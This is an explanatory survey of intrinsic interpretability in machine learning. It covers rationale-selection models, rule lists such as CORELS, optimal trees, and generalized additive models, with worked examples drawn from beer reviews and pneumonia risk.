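# Built-in explanations in machine learning: how methods compare in format, scope, supervision and performance

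## What a built-in explanation is

A built-in explanation, also known as an intrinsic explanation, accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction with parts that the model itself uses to reach it. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour is learned from examples. Some models are short enough to read. For example, a doctor can go down a list of six rules and see why a patient counts as high-risk. Neural networks, however, turn an input into an output through thousands or billions of learned numbers. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the label "black box" to structures that are complex, non-linear and very hard to explain to laypeople. Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to examine a black box after training and compute an account of its behaviour, whereas a built-in explanation is designed into the model's own computation.

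*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea of explainable AI to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason over statements in a formal language, which people could follow and amend. Expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge, lost favour in the 1990s because so much of that knowledge is implicit and hard to write down. Neural networks, which do not need it written down, became the dominant approach. The name "explainable AI" caught on after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set out a programme to develop models that people can explain and that still keep a high level of learning performance. Most work on built-in explanations has the same two aims.

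The terminology is inconsistent. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, treat "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. Researchers have not agreed on how "interpretable" differs from "explainable". *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves "explainability" for links between a model's behaviour and physical principles or causes, whereas *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) uses "explainability" for the mechanics of the model.

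### The computation-path test

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies a component as intrinsic rather than post-hoc if it lies on the computation path from input to output, so that changing the component changes the output.

Suppose a model reads an invented beer review, "the aroma is stale, but the price is fair", and predicts that the reviewer rated the aroma 1.5 out of 5 stars. The explanation is a highlight on the word "stale". *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a model for real beer reviews in which one network selects a few words, called the rationale, and a second network predicts the rating from those words alone. If this model highlights "stale", the highlight is intrinsic, because sending "fair" forward instead changes the second network's input and will normally change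 the rating. An ordinary network receives the whole review, and its prediction can be explained afterwards with LIME, a popular post-hoc method that removes words at random, records how the output changes and fits a small linear model to the results. LIME may well highlight "stale" too, but erasing its highlight doesn't change the rating, because the network computed the rating before LIME ran.

With sentences, the order of events decides the matter. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders down for an input x, a prediction ŷ and an explanation z:

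- Predict-then-explain: the model draws ŷ from p(ŷ | x), then z from p(z | x, ŷ). The sentence comes too late to affect the rating.
- Explain-then-predict: the model draws z from p(z | x), then ŷ from p(ŷ | x, z). The sentence is on the path.

A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, follows the explain-then-predict order. Because the second step takes in both the review x and the sentence z, the formula allows the model to rely on x and ignore z. To find out whether the sentence affects the rating, someone has to alter the sentence and see whether the rating changes.

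Other definitions are looser. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) defines a method as self-explaining if the explanation arises as part of the prediction process, and Ji and colleagues require the model to produce explanation and prediction simultaneously. If timing were the only test, a network with two separate outputs, one for the rating and one for a sentence, would qualify even if neither output influenced the other. Schwalbe and Finzel put such additional outputs in a separate category from intrinsic models, and the computation-path test excludes them. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) find no consistent definition or test in the literature and propose their own criterion from graph theory.

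*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the basic reason for requiring an explanation to lie on the path to the prediction. Standard training optimises for prediction and creates no explanatory variables coupled to that prediction, so a post-hoc method has to look for an explanation that training did not build in. It may find one, but this is not guaranteed.

### Four axes, and one review in five formats

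Built-in explanations differ in format, scope, supervision and the type of model that contains them. Surveys classify explanations in different ways. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, for instance, also separates methods that fit one kind of model from methods that fit any. That distinction does not apply here, because a built-in explanation belongs to its own model by definition.

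Format is the form an explanation takes. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates four formats with a single loan application, and the beer review can illustrate them too, with a sentence added. Scope is what the explanation covers. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, while a local one covers a single prediction.

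| Format | Explanation of the 1.5-star aroma rating | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If "stale" occurs within three words of "aroma", predict 1.5 stars | Global |
| Highlight | the aroma is **stale**, but the price is fair | Local |
| Concept scores | Staleness 0.9, fruitiness 0.1 | Local |
| Similar example | A training review, "smells stale and papery", with an aroma rating of 1.5 | Local |
| Sentence | "The rating is low because the reviewer found the aroma stale." | Local |

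The formats carry different amounts of information. With the highlight, the reader must work out that "stale" describes the aroma and not, say, the label design. Sun describes highlights that mark pairs of words or phrases, here "aroma" with "stale", which show that connection. Curves are another common format, but they need a numerical input, such as the beer's alcohol content, and this review has none.

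Ji and colleagues show how explanations in the same format can be global or local. In a linear model, f(x) = a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ, let xᵢ be 1 if word i occurs in the review and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of "stale" is then the same in every review, say −1.5, and the list of coefficients is a global explanation. If a network instead computes the coefficients afresh for each input, so that aᵢ becomes αᵢ(x), they form a local explanation, and "stale" may get −1.5 in one review and close to 0 in another that contains "anything but stale". *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some explanations lie between local and global and cover a group of inputs, such as all the cases that a model wrongly assigned to one class.

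### Supervision, and what stays opaque

Supervision describes what a model learns its explanations from. Supervised explanations are learned from examples in which people marked or wrote the correct explanation. For example, annotators underline "stale" in this review and the corresponding words in thousands of others. Weakly supervised explanations are learned from task labels alone, or from cheap or automatic annotations. Lei and colleagues call their rationales unsupervised because nobody marks words for the model, but the model still uses the star ratings to learn which words to select, so the rationales count as weakly supervised here.

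Automatic annotation can be very simple. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) checks for single words, for example treating "delicious" in a restaurant review as a sign of a positive opinion. In *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021), Belém, Balayan and colleagues used the rules of an existing payment-fraud system, which flagged transactions when, for example, a user had tried several cards in a week. They mapped each rule to concepts such as "Suspicious Payment" to get noisy concept labels for millions of transactions, and combined these with a small set labelled by people.

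In human-in-the-loop training, people inspect the model's explanations, and their corrections change the model. Teso and colleagues describe an early system, EluciDebug, that sorted emails into work and personal. It listed the words behind each decision and let the user raise or lower each word's weight. If the beer model highlighted "the price is fair", a user could strike it out, and the developers would retrain the model with a penalty for selecting that phrase.

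The remaining axis, model type, is a matter of how much a person can read. A white-box model is readable throughout. A black-box component is a part, usually a neural network, whose computation a person cannot read. Many built-in explanations sit in models that mix the two, and Belém and colleagues' design is typical: opaque hidden layers produce concept scores, and a final layer turns the scores into a decision. With the scores from the table, a readable final layer for the beer review could be

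rating = 3.2 − 2 × staleness + 1 × fruitiness = 3.2 − 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.5.

Anyone can check this sum, and lowering staleness to 0.1 raises the rating to 3.1, so the scores pass the computation-path test. They don't show why the network scored staleness at 0.9. The model of Lei and colleagues leaves more unexplained, since both the network that selects the words and the network that rates them are black boxes. Some designers also add a side channel that lets unnamed information bypass the concepts to preserve accuracy. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsic, so an intrinsic explanation can omit part of what drives the output.

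A white-box model can become too large to read. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines readability relative to a user with limited time and computing power. Its example is a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but useless to a human.

In principle, the four axes vary independently. Concept scores may be based on expert labels or crude rules, and a rule may be the whole model or one step inside a network. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* lists both self-explaining and post-hoc methods under numeric, visual and mixed formats, so format does not determine whether an explanation is built in. In practice, some combinations are much more common than others. Teso and colleagues find that people who edit a model by hand tend to work with global rules, while methods that learn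 from explanations tend to use local ones.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the two because an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the beer model had learned to give low aroma ratings to any review that contains "but". Highlighting "but" would then be faithful but convince nobody, while nearly everybody would accept a highlight on "stale", even though it would be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a judge consults a model's prediction of reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

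Researchers disagree about whether built-in explanations are inherently faithful. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, hold that they are. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that a claim of inherent interpretability has to be verified. Their example is attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to a network's next step. Yang and colleagues use attention as their standard case of an intrinsic local explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg cite work that casts doubt on its faithfulness. Both positions are partly right. A decision tree is a faithful explanation of itself because the tree is the model. Attention weights are only one part of a longer computation, so a true statement about them can still mislead readers about the whole. Formal conditions for faithfulness are meant to establish how misleading such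 a statement can be.

### Three meanings of "for performance"

Designers often promise that a built-in explanation will be good for performance, and they do not all promise the same thing.

The most modest claim made for built-in explanations is that they don't reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues note that transparent models historically lacked the power for complex language tasks, but Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between transparency and accuracy is "an artefact of model design".

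A more ambitious aim is to improve accuracy. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), most research on natural-language explanations has this aim, on the reasoning that a model that has to give reasons should generalise better. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) argues that explanations are useful for teaching a model because they add the reason for an answer, which a label alone leaves out.

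Designers may also mean that the model relies less on accidental patterns in its data. Teso and colleagues mention watermarks that happen to appear on images of one class. A model can score well in training by detecting the watermark and then fail on images without it. The pattern is subtler in the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, where ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of about 0.64, so a model can predict aroma fairly well from remarks about taste. If it stops using those remarks, its accuracy may fall on reviews from the same website and rise on reviews of beers that taste good and smell bad. A claim about performance therefore means little unless it specifies the test data.

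### Four views of where to build it in

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others want the whole model to be readable, for instance as a short rule list or an additive model, which sums separate functions of one or two input features each. Others accept a black-box network if it gives a reason with each prediction, in highlighted words or in a sentence. A third group would make the network decide using things people already recognise. These can be human-named properties, which form a layer called a concept bottleneck, or prototypes, which are stored examples that the network compares with the input. Some researchers care less about what the model displays than about what it learns, and use people's explanations to train it.

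## Making the whole model readable

The most demanding of the four views is that a person should be able to read the entire model. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, with bail, parole, lending and medicine in mind. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that black boxes are rarely needed in these fields.

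### Why not just explain the black box?

Rudin writes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched a black box completely would be the same function and would make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. Interpretable models avoid this problem because, as Rudin writes, they "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

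Two models can give the same predictions for different reasons, so a model that matches another's predictions does not necessarily explain them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used widely to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, outsiders cannot inspect it to check whether it uses race.

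Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

A narrow statement about a model can be exactly true, so the claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. For example, anyone with access to a lender's model can check "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" by running the model on the altered application. Rudin has a different objection to such statements, which is that they don't help a judge or a lender weigh facts missing from the database, such as an unusually serious crime. A transparent model lets them see that the seriousness of the crime is not among its inputs.

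### Why a readable model is likely to exist

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or number of prior arrests, and offers a mathematical reason, the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

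{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f\* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is how much extra loss the analyst will tolerate. If the best model gets 27% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 28% wrong.

These models can be very different from one another. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven types of model on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, and most of them performed about equally well. When they scrambled one input, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, the loss rose by 18% for one model made of many small decision trees and by 1% for an additive model.

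A geometric argument connects the existence of many good models to the existence of a simple one. It treats each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. This assumption is plausible for decision trees, since a shallow tree can often approximate a deep one. If a ball of radius δ around a complex model fits entirely inside the Rashomon set, the simple model in that ball is accurate too. Each additional ball that fits in the set without overlapping the others guarantees another simple, accurate model.

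So the argument needs a large Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues attribute large sets to noise, meaning that the inputs do not determine the outcomes. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record may differ in whether the police arrest them again. When outcomes are noisy, a complex model easily fits chance patterns in the training sample and then does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by switching to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are about equally good.

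The Rashomon argument depends on noise in the data, which also limits where it applies. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that image recognition has little noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Very complex networks dominate there and in language processing, and the argument gives no reason to expect that a short rule list could replace them.

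For tabular data, Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick preliminary check. If several standard algorithms score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. Rudin considers a legal mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would bar organisations from deploying a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Someone would have to find that model, which can be a very hard computational problem.

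### Rule lists and trees that are provably the best

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), introduced an algorithm called CORELS. From arrest records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this complete model:

1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has 2–3 prior offences, predict an arrest.
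3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on these data. Anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a man with no record if he is 20 but not if he is 21, and can dispute whether a court should act on that difference.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = error + λ × number of rules

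where the error is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong and λ is a penalty that the designer chooses. The default at the end does not count as a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Two rules with 20% error score 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. Five rules with 19% error score 0.19 + 0.05 = 0.24, so the shorter list wins. With λ = 0.001 the scores would be 0.202 and 0.195, and the longer list would win.

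Trying every list is impractical, because a hundred candidate conditions already give more than nine billion ordered lists of five. CORELS therefore uses branch and bound, which builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and works out the best score that any continuation could reach. The first matching rule decides each case, so later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones, and adding rules only increases the penalty. The errors plus the penalty so far are thus a lower bound on the score of every list that starts with the same rules.

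Suppose the best complete list found so far scores 0.22, with λ = 0.01:

- Three opening rules that already misclassify 20% of the data have a bound of 0.23. CORELS discards every list that begins with them.
- Two opening rules that misclassify 19.5% have a bound of 0.215, so a list that stops there could still win. One more rule would raise the bound to 0.225, so CORELS discards all the longer versions.
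- A list with more than 22 rules would score above 0.22 on the penalty alone.
- A rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases cannot prevent enough errors to pay for itself.

CORELS also compares unfinished lists that contain the same conditions in different orders and extends only the best of them. According to Angelino and colleagues, most problems of a reasonable size would be unsolvable without this step. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes.

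The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions that the designer supplied, so it does not guarantee accuracy on new cases. Its main use is in diagnosing poor performance. When an ordinary rule-learning algorithm performs badly, nobody knows whether it missed a good list or no good list existed. CORELS can distinguish these cases.

Decision trees raise the same problem on a larger scale. The standard algorithm, CART (1984), is greedy. It picks the best single question, then the best next question in each branch, and prunes the tree afterwards. It never reconsiders an early choice, and it doesn't show how much better another tree might be. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, which minimises the error plus a penalty λ for each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. *Interpretable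 Machine Learning* (2021) compares the two on a classic test dataset, where CART grew a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT one with nine.

GOSDT breaks the problem into smaller ones, since the best subtree on one side of a question does not depend on the subtree on the other. It identifies each smaller problem by the training cases that reach it. Selecting patients over 60 and then those with diabetes leaves the same group as selecting in the reverse order, so GOSDT solves that problem once. Bounds like those in CORELS eliminate much of the remaining search. On the FICO loan data, GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree that performed comparably to the black boxes.

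Finding the best tree is still very hard in the worst case. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical range at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features. By 2025, Rudin reported that accurate sparse trees take seconds or minutes to find, even on large datasets. Researchers can now use an algorithm called TreeFARMS to list all the good trees instead of just one, and an expert can then choose the tree that best fits what is known about the subject.

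### Additive models

Rule lists and small trees sort people into a few groups. Where risk changes gradually with age or blood pressure, a curve describes it better. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has one curve per feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of "yes". The function g converts E[y] to a scale on which the contributions can be added, usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve a reader can plot. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

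Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe how methods for drawing the curves have changed. In 1986 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani used smooth curves. Later researchers built each curve from small decision trees, which can follow sudden jumps. Neural additive models, introduced in 2021, use a separate neural network for each feature. Each network is a black box, but it takes only one number as input, so a plot of its output against that number shows everything it does.

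A plain GAM cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. GA²M adds terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features, which readers can view as heat maps. Training first fits the best GAM, then ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the top few. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular implementation, adds up many shallow trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the others. Since each tree uses only one feature or one pair, the trees for a feature add up to a single curve.

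The following invented numbers show how such a model might calculate a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.10 |
| Age 85 | +0.35 |
| High blood urea nitrogen (a possible sign of kidney damage) | +0.50 |
| History of asthma | −0.25 |
| Age and urea nitrogen together | +0.10 |
| **Sum** | **−1.40** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.40), or about 20%. Without the asthma term, the sum would be −1.15 and the probability 24%, so asthma lowers this patient's predicted risk by four percentage points. For a healthier patient whose sum is −4 before the asthma term, the same −0.25 lowers the predicted risk only from 1.8% to 1.4%. The height of a curve therefore can't be read as percentage points, because its effect on the predicted risk depends on the patient's other terms.

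Additive models are also harder to grasp as a whole than short rule lists. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and values sparse models because they show how the variables work together. A reader can keep a list of three rules in mind, but can only read an additive model with fifty curves one curve at a time.

### The asthma curve

Reading a model one curve at a time can still be very useful, as a well-known medical case shows. In the mid-1990s a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. Another method learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

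Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to produce this difference. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the care that protected them.

The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and it knew several ways to correct this. It rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what else they had learned that needed correcting. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern, but anyone could change its asthma weight by hand.

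Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that were not in the 1990s rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and believes the old neural network had learned these patterns too.

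The curves revealed the asthma effect before any hospital used the model because their scope was global, showing each effect for all patients at once. An explanation of a single prediction would have revealed it only to someone who happened to examine a patient with asthma and then suspected that the effect was general. The curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset stored normal heart rates as zero, leaving no recorded values in that range. In a similar model, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) found that the predicted likelihood of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, a jump that experts can smooth out by editing the curve.

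However, the model showed only a downward step for asthma, and the danger was recognised by people who knew how hospitals treat the condition. A less surprising error might have passed unnoticed. Caruana points out that whether the step is an error depends on the model's purpose. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not.

The step also depends on which other features the model contains. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), if the developers added a feature for the care that patients received and retrained the model, the asthma curve would probably reverse and show that asthma raises the risk.

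### When the curves are ambiguous

Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence is a general weakness of additive models, and warn against calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use without further qualification. The weakness arises because the data constrain only the sum of the curves, and different sets of curves can have the same sum.

In one harmless version of this, one curve is raised by a constant and another is lowered by the same constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Developers can prevent it by requiring each curve to average zero.

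Correlated features are a more serious matter. Take two features that are always equal in the training data, x₁ = x₂. The following three models then make identical predictions on those data:

- x₁
- 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
- 3x₁ − 2x₂

In the first model x₂ is irrelevant, in the second it raises the risk, and in the third it lowers it. The data give no reason to prefer any of them. Zhang and colleagues show a less extreme case with artificial data whose true causes they know. One feature, X₅, affects the outcome directly and is roughly the square of another, X₃. They trained one neural additive model with X₅ and another with X₃ in its place. The typical errors were 0.528 and 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would conclude that X₃ was a direct cause.

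Penalties that push the curves to be less correlated do not fully solve this. In another experiment, the outcome depended on the smaller of two highly correlated features, an interaction that a plain additive model has to divide between two curves. As the penalty increased, the curves became less correlated but remained dependent in nonlinear ways, so each feature's separate contribution was still unclear. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one, which algorithms for listing Rashomon sets make possible.

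None of this refutes Rudin's central claim. Each of the three models above is a faithful account of itself, so a reader who works through it will predict its output correctly. But it would be a mistake to treat the curve for x₂ as a fact about patients. Rudin makes the same distinction, using "explanation" for how a model works, not how the world works. Still, people often read the curves to learn about the world, and the pneumonia case is famous because doctors could connect a curve to what happens in hospitals.

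Interactions make the model itself harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a GA²M for bicycle rentals that spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps. Every part of the model can still be inspected, but the contribution of 8 am no longer has a unique value, because each heat map belongs to two features jointly. The paper proposes replacing the heat maps with several curves per feature, each of which applies under a certain condition. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122. One drawback is that the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, so moving from 6 to 7 am causes a jump that the hour's own curve does not show. The plots mark such places with a dotted line.

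### Proofs about single predictions

Another response is to prove which features guarantee a prediction, instead of reading the curves. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, look for the smallest such set of features. If a patient's age and urea nitrogen form this set, the model will classify the patient as high-risk however the other features vary within a stated range.

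For neural networks in general, finding the smallest set can take an exponential number of checks, each of which is itself a hard problem. Earlier work showed that for neural additive models without interactions, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that adding interactions makes the problem as hard as it is for neural networks in general, even if each interaction is limited to a fixed number of features.

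They offer two ways around this. One is to use models with few interactions and little overlap between them. The other is a stricter test, which they illustrate with a model of three yes-or-no features and two terms. With x₁ and x₃ fixed, the terms are −2 and 3 if x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 if x₂ = 1. The sum is 1 either way, so x₁ and x₃ are enough to guarantee a positive result. The stricter test uses the worst value of x₂ for each term separately, which gives −2 − 2 = −4, so the set fails. The test may therefore require more features than necessary, but any set that passes is sufficient. It also takes much less computation, because a program can examine the terms one at a time. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the new methods gave much smaller sets than earlier algorithms did, for models more accurate than additive networks without interactions.

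These guarantees resolve only part of the ambiguity. Moving a constant from one curve to another does not affect them, but correlated features remain a problem because two models that fit the data equally well can have different smallest sets, and each proof applies to only one model. The explanations are also local, so they would not have given the pneumonia team its overview of what the model had learned.

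These post-hoc sets are provably true of the model, which makes them an exception to Rudin's statement that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. This is possible because they describe much less of the model than a rule list does. Each set identifies features that are enough to fix one prediction, but not how the model combines them.

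## Giving a reason with each prediction

Rule lists and additive models need inputs that already mean something to people. A photograph contains only pixel values, and "light" in a beer review can refer to the colour, the body or the alcohol, so a model for images or language has to learn its own features. Ji and colleagues point out that a decision tree works well once people have defined the features, but can't be included in the gradient-based training that a network uses to learn new ones. Many researchers therefore leave the network opaque and make it give a reason with each prediction.

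The best argument for giving a reason with each prediction is that people who want an explanation usually want it for a single decision. A list of everything a model looks for on scans would not tell a patient what it found on hers. People checking a model's work often need to examine single decisions too. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) gives the example of someone who has to classify a large collection of documents and make sure that the classifications make sense. Reading every document would take far too long, but reading one highlighted passage in each may be feasible.

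Post-hoc methods such as LIME also highlight passages, but they don't ensure that the network relied on those passages. Lei and colleagues ensured this by withholding the rest of the text from the network.

### Selecting words, then predicting

Their model rates the aroma of a beer in three steps:

1. A network called the selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability.
2. The selector draws a 1 or a 0 for each word according to its probability. The words that draw a 1 are the rationale.
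3. A second network, the predictor, receives the rationale and nothing else, and outputs a rating.

Training adjusts both networks to lower the expected value of

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here y is the reviewer's rating and ŷ is the predicted rating, both rescaled from 0–5 stars to 0–1. The 1 or 0 drawn for word t is zₜ. The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the places where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, so it favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

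For the review "the aroma is stale, but the price is fair", with a true rating of 1.5 stars and λ₁ = 0.0003, the costs might look like this (the predicted ratings are invented):

| Selected words | Predicted stars | Squared error | Words | Breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stale | 1.75 | 0.0025 | 1 | 2 | 0.0040 |
| aroma … stale | 1.6 | 0.0004 | 2 | 4 | 0.0034 |
| the aroma is stale | 1.6 | 0.0004 | 4 | 1 | **0.0022** |
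| the price is fair | 3.0 | 0.0900 | 4 | 1 | 0.0918 |
| the whole review | 1.5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.0027 |

The method selects "The aroma is stale". Dropping "the" and "is" would remove two words but add three breaks. The result depends on the penalties, which the designer chooses. With λ₁ = 0.0001, the method selects the whole review, which explains nothing, and with λ₁ = 0.003, it selects only "stale".

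### How to train a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each learned number would change the loss. A word is either in the rationale or out of it, so its selection can't change by a small amount. The expected loss over all possible selections does change smoothly, but nobody can compute it for a realistic text because there are too many selections. The nine words above have 512 possible selections, and an average review in the beer data, at 145 words, has more than 10⁴³.

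Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a few random draws instead. They use the identity

gradient of the expected cost = E[ cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ ]

where θ stands for the selector's learned numbers and p(z | x) is the probability that it gives to selection z. For each review, the program draws a few selections, computes their costs and shifts probability away from the expensive ones. If it draws "the aroma is stale" and "the price is fair", the second pushes about 40 times as hard on the selector, because its cost is about 40 times as high. This technique, called REINFORCE, needs no gradient through the choice itself. Its drawback is noise, since a handful of draws says little about 10⁴³ possibilities.

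Bastings and colleagues replace the draw of 0 or 1 with one that can also fall in between. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

It then sets z to 0 if t is negative, to 1 if t is above 1, and to t otherwise. The selector chooses a and b for each word. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06, so the word is removed. A draw of 0.5 gives z = 0.58, so the predictor receives a weakened version of the word. A draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08, so the word stays at full strength. Because t varies smoothly with a and b, ordinary gradients can train the selector. The expected number of selected words also has an exact formula, so a designer can set a target, such as 13% of the text, and let training adjust the penalty to meet it.

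Most later models use another relaxation, the Gumbel-softmax, often in a "straight-through" version. In that version, the selector computes a soft score for each word and rounds it to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives the text, but the gradient is calculated as if there had been no rounding. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) starts with very soft scores, which give steadier gradients, and sharpens them during training until they are nearly 0 or 1.

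### Why ratings alone are enough

The selector can learn from the star ratings because the predictor's error stays high unless the selected words carry information about the rating. If the selector picks only "the price is fair", the predictor has no information about the aroma, and training uses the resulting error to adjust the selector.

Lei and colleagues trained their model on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect of the beer. They used human annotations only for testing, on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it describes. Of the words the model selected, 96% came from the right sentences for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Selecting the words with the highest attention weights gave 81%, 88% and 65%. The relaxation by Bastings and colleagues reached 98%, 97% and 90% while selecting the same amount of text, 13% for appearance and 7%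 for smell and palate. The test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct.

The ratings must also distinguish the aspects from one another. Because the ratings of different aspects are correlated, Lei and colleagues first selected reviews in which one aspect's rating was hard to predict from the others. They left out taste because its ratings still followed the overall score too closely.

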